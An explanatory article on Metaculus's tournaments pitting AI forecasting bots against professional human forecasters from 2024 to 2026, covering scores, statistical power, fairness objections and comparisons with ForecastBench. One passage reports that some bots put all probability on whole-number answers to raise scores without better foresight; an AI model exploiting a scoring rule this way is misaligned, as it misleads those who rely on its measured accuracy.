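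The GPT-4o bot had a higher average score than the Claude bot, but their confidence intervals overlapped so much that the order means little. The GPT-3.5 bot was significantly worse than both. It came last of the 55 bots and would have done better if it had answered 50% on every question. Metaculus had expected GPT-4o to beat GPT-3.5, but not by so much.

Metaculus's posts give different ranks for the GPT-4o bot. One written after the following tournament puts it third, but three later ones, including the report on spring 2026, put it fourth. It was fourth on the official leaderboard, and Metaculus's *AI Forecasting Benchmark* confirms that MWG and histerio came second and third. The third-place figure may come from the weighted ranking in the October results, since weighting had already moved the bot up several places in September. The Claude bot came 13th.

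A single prompt had outperformed nearly all of the bots that people built for the tournament, many of which used several cooperating agents or long chains of prompts. This surprised Metaculus. Wilson and Bash later concluded from several rounds that the choice of language model matters most and that the prompts and code around it add only a little. The first tournament is weak evidence for that view, because it doesn't show how much each builder's additions helped or hurt. A hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot was later a clear exception. It finished eighth in the first tournament, behind the GPT-4o template. In early 2025 it finished eighth again, this time using GPT-4o, while the template bot on the same model came 44th of 45.

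The template bots' worst forecasts often began with bad information. Mf-bot-1 gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz, Kamala Harris's running mate, would cease to be the Democratic candidate for vice-president by 1 October 2024. Harris had chosen him in August, long after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model depended on its news search for that fact. The search results didn't mention it, and the model misunderstood the question completely. Walz stayed on the ticket, and a 99% forecast on an event that doesn't happen has a Baseline score of −564, enough to cancel the gains from many good forecasts.

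In September Metaculus had said that inaccurate information, rather than poor reasoning, was a big source of the template bots' errors, and that better news would be the easiest way to improve them. The Walz error is harder to attribute to bad information alone, because a question about whether someone will "cease to be" the candidate implies that he is the candidate now. A careful reader could have worked that out without any news. For the next tournament, Metaculus replaced Perplexity with another news service, AskNews, and kept the same prompt.

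## Objections to the comparison, and what repeating it to 2026 showed

Metaculus has repeated the comparison five times since the first tournament, in a series it now calls FutureEval. Ten Pros took part each time, and their combined forecast was more accurate than the bot team's in every round, but by 2026 the gap had almost disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that the Pros had led the latest round by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935).

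| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 (the first tournament) | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | −2.5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | – |

Each of the first five rounds compared bots with Pros on 93 to 113 questions, and the 2024 figures are weighted counts. The Summer 2026 interval is estimated from the p-value. Metaculus also held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but its series of Pro comparisons doesn't include that season.

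The later rounds help assess several objections to the first round. Readers raised the objection about effect sizes, and Metaculus pointed out some of the other weaknesses. The remaining objections are inferences from the published design and figures.

### Too few questions

The interval for the first tournament ended only 0.7 points short of zero because the scores varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 57 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, a two-sided test needs roughly this many independent questions:

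(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of getting such a result from 50% to 80%. The formula gives about 200 questions for a gap of 11.3 points and about 1,000, or ten rounds of Pro forecasts, for a gap of 5 points. With 113 questions, the first tournament had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true gap of 11.3 points.

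A test this weak also tends to overestimate the gaps it detects. Only a gap of more than 10.5 points could be statistically significant in that round, so if the true gap was 5 points, any significant measured lead for the Pros would have been more than twice the true size.

Luck helped the top bot on a Q4 2024 question about whether Nvidia would have the world's largest market value at the end of the year. The bot wrongly put the company's value at $1.2 trillion and gave a probability of 3%. The Pros had the correct value, $3.6 trillion, and gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points despite its error. At full weight, that is enough to raise its average for the whole round by 1.3 points.

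Metaculus published the Q4 results under the title *Bots Are Closing The Gap*. In the comments, a reader called MaxRa suggested that the summary report effect sizes instead of statistical significance. Another reader agreed, having first taken "not with statistical significance" to mean that the bots were almost as good as the Pros, and pointed out that a study with a single question could have reported the same thing. The criticism was fair, because the difference in that round was large. The Pros' discrimination was 44 percentage points, compared with 26 for the top bot.

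A Metaculus author conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic" and described both 2024 rounds as null results, but only the Q4 result was null (p = 0.079). The Q3 result was significant (p = 0.036), and Wilson counts it among the Pros' three significant wins. The bots' 2.4-point improvement between the two rounds could easily have been due to chance.

### A method chosen with partial results in view

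Metaculus proposed its rule for choosing the bot team in September 2024, after it had already compared the bots with the Pros on the questions that had resolved. This was late by Metaculus's own standard, but the rule shows little sign of bias towards the Pros, since it was meant to find the most accurate combination of top bots on questions the Pros had not answered.

Metaculus then departed from its plan by ranking the bots by the lower end of their confidence intervals instead of by the t ratio. In the Q4 table of ten bots, switching between the two measures would swap fourth and fifth place, and eighth and ninth, but the same bot leads on both. The first tournament's result was only narrowly significant, so even a small change in the team's membership could have mattered.

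In Q1 2025, Wilson and Bash used a simpler rule, which they chose before they knew the results. They picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on the bot-only questions. Later evidence suggests that the exact size of a small team matters little. In Spring 2026, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2 against the Pros, while the best bot alone scored −4.5. The Q4 2024 team had only one bot, so its score may understate what several bots could have done together. Very large teams do worse, however. In Summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

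### Whether the contest was fair

The main comparison in the first tournament was between a group of bots and a group of people. Liptay also compared 34 individual bots with the Pro median, which favored the Pros because a median cancels many individual errors. A bot could be as good as a typical Pro and still lose to the median of all ten.

Later rounds also ranked individual bots and Pros together. All ten Pros finished ahead of every bot in Q1 and Q2 2025. Nine did so in Spring 2026, and four in Summer 2026, when Pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings use total scores, which penalize bots that miss questions. In Spring 2026, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, although it had a higher average score than six of the Pros.

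The Pros also had more time. In the first tournament, people typically had one to three days for a question, and the bots had 24 hours. In Spring 2026, the Pros had three days and the bots had an hour and a half. But the bots' window came at the end of the Pros' three days, so a bot could use news that appeared after a Pro had stopped working on the question. The extra time is reasonable if the contest is meant to test whether bots can match the best human work, but not if it is meant to compare them at equal effort.

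In Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. They probably could in 2024 as well, since they worked in a shared private project and Metaculus later wrote that they had had time to practise as a team. The bots had no such exchange while a question was open, because Metaculus kept their rationales private until it closed. The tournament therefore compared people who could cooperate with programs that worked separately and whose forecasts were combined only by taking the median.

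Some features of the later rounds favoured the bots. When a numerical question could only have a whole-number answer, a few bots put all their probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores without better knowledge of the future, and people who had to draw their forecasts on a screen could not easily do the same. Metaculus converted these questions to a format that removed the advantage. Its software also rejected extremely bad numerical forecasts, which protected bots from their worst errors, though people had the same protection.

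### Whether better bots were possible

Anyone could enter, and many entrants were hobbyists with limited time and money, so the best bot in the tournament was not necessarily the best that AI could have produced. Phil Godzin spent between 15 and 40 hours on the bot that won Q4 2024, and four other prize-winners in that round spent less than 15 hours.

The objection that entrants didn't pay for the best models is weak for the first tournament, because Metaculus entered both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models on sale that summer. It is more serious for 2025, when most entrants avoided OpenAI's more expensive reasoning models, o1 and o3, because of the price. Metaculus's own template bot came first in Q1 with o1 and second in Q2 with o3. But these bots were also on the bot teams that lost clearly to the Pros, so entrants' reluctance to pay cannot fully explain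 the losses.

It is harder to say how much the bots would have gained from more effort. In Q2 2025 the three best outside entrants were students or hobbyists, ahead of several companies, and the time prize-winners had spent on their bots correlated only weakly with their scores (0.20). Seven of the ten best bot makers in Spring 2026 were hobbyists, but by then elaborate bots had an advantage over simple ones. The best template bot came 18th of 173, and for the first time no template bot was in the top ten. The 2024 result therefore measures what entrants had built by that summer, and better programs using the same models might have done better.

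### Why the scores are not one trend

The first four scores are compatible with no change, although the series as a whole seems to show the bots falling further behind in 2025 and then suddenly catching up. Metaculus suggested that the true score might have been about −15 across those four. A standard test of whether they differ by more than luck would explain gives a p-value of about 0.3.

Metaculus also deliberately asked more uncertain questions in Q4 2024, and the bot team's Baseline score on the bot-only questions fell from 62 to 29. A Head-to-head score is less sensitive to difficulty because both sides answer the same question. But the two sides have more room to disagree on uncertain questions than on an event that is almost sure to happen, where both will forecast close to 99%.

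In 2025, Metaculus began to ask numerical and multiple-choice questions directly instead of splitting them into yes-or-no questions. The bots scored −37.5 on multiple choice in Q1 and −32.9 in Q2. On yes-or-no questions alone they scored −9.8 and −14.8, much closer to their 2024 results. The new formats thus account for most of the apparent decline in Q1 and part of it in Q2, although each score comes from a few dozen questions at most.

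The Pros may also have improved. They had practised together, and AI tools could speed up their research, which makes them a less purely human benchmark. The Pros Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's forecasting patterns had helped more than the tools.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, September 2026) reports that the bot team's score rose by 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. That rise is about four times the standard error of the difference, which is much too large to be luck. The bots improved on all three types of question and scored 3.5 points above the Pros on the numerical ones.

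The two sides' forecasts had also become more alike. The published interval implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points in Spring 2026, compared with 57 in the first tournament. With that little variation, about 100 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The result makes a Pro lead of more than 5 points unlikely, but does not show that the two sides were equal. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots made up most of the difference with larger wins. In 2024, the bots had also won less often but by larger margins.

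The summer 2026 gap is tiny, but its wider interval makes it less informative than it looks. Wilson found no significant change from the spring (p = 0.784). Progress since the first tournament is also less certain than the scores alone might suggest, because the 2024 score was too imprecise to be a good baseline. The rise from −11.3 to −1.25 has a standard error of about 5.6 points (p ≈ 0.08).

### A fixed bot in a changing field

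Metaculus kept entering its GPT-4o template bot, and the bot's rank offers another way to measure progress. If the bot stays the same while its rank falls, its rivals must have improved. It came 4th of 55 in the first tournament, 17th of 44 in Q4 2024, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2 2025.

This is decent evidence that the other bots improved, but the bot was not a perfect control. OpenAI changed GPT-4o slightly during this time, and Metaculus changed the bot's news service and made small changes to its prompt. Ranks also depend on who enters, and Metaculus itself ran 42 of the 96 bots in Q2 2025. The GPT-4o bot finished ahead of 15% of its rivals in that round, up from 2% in the previous one. The template bot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a more erratic record, placing 13th of 55, 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96.

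A contest against people supports the conclusion that newer models were better. Wilson and Bash entered two template bots in the Quarterly Cup in early 2025, against 617 participants. The o1 bot came 25th and the GPT-4o bot 547th. The o1 bot's rank probably overstates its forecasting skill, because a program can easily answer every question and update its forecasts often, but the GPT-4o bot had the same advantage.

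Other things being equal, better bots should have narrowed the gap to the Pros, but the gap had not narrowed by Q2 2025. The new question formats and the Pros' own improvement are plausible reasons. The intervals are also so wide that a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

### Evidence from other comparisons

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. By Brier score, the best models seemed to beat the human crowd but were significantly less accurate than a group of experts. This is consistent with the Pros' clear lead up to mid-2025, but the check is only partly independent because the questions come from the same platform. The evidence that models beat the crowd is weaker. Wilson and Bash found that the combined forecast of Quarterly Cup participants beat a bot team by 4.8 points in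 early 2025, though on only 27 questions.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have shown exceptional accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results similar to those of Metaculus's 2026 rounds. Its comparison is less direct than Metaculus's because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

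Critics also doubt how much independent forecasting ForecastBench measures, because it shows forecasters the market price on some questions and they can copy it. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none demonstrably did better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also raises the copying problem, and objects that forecasters can answer some of the market questions from sports databases or climate records. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the outcome, but its objection about copying is serious. The objection applies less to Metaculus's tournament, which hides the Pros' forecasts and avoids questions for which a probability is already available elsewhere. Its near-tie in 2026 is therefore more convincing evidence than ForecastBench's results, which are still useful confirmation.

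In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers the best language models close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but he also cites public standings. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. The Cup rewards frequent updates, which suits bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much participation matters there: a template bot using Claude came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

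In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He put general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. He considered conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, still an open challenge.
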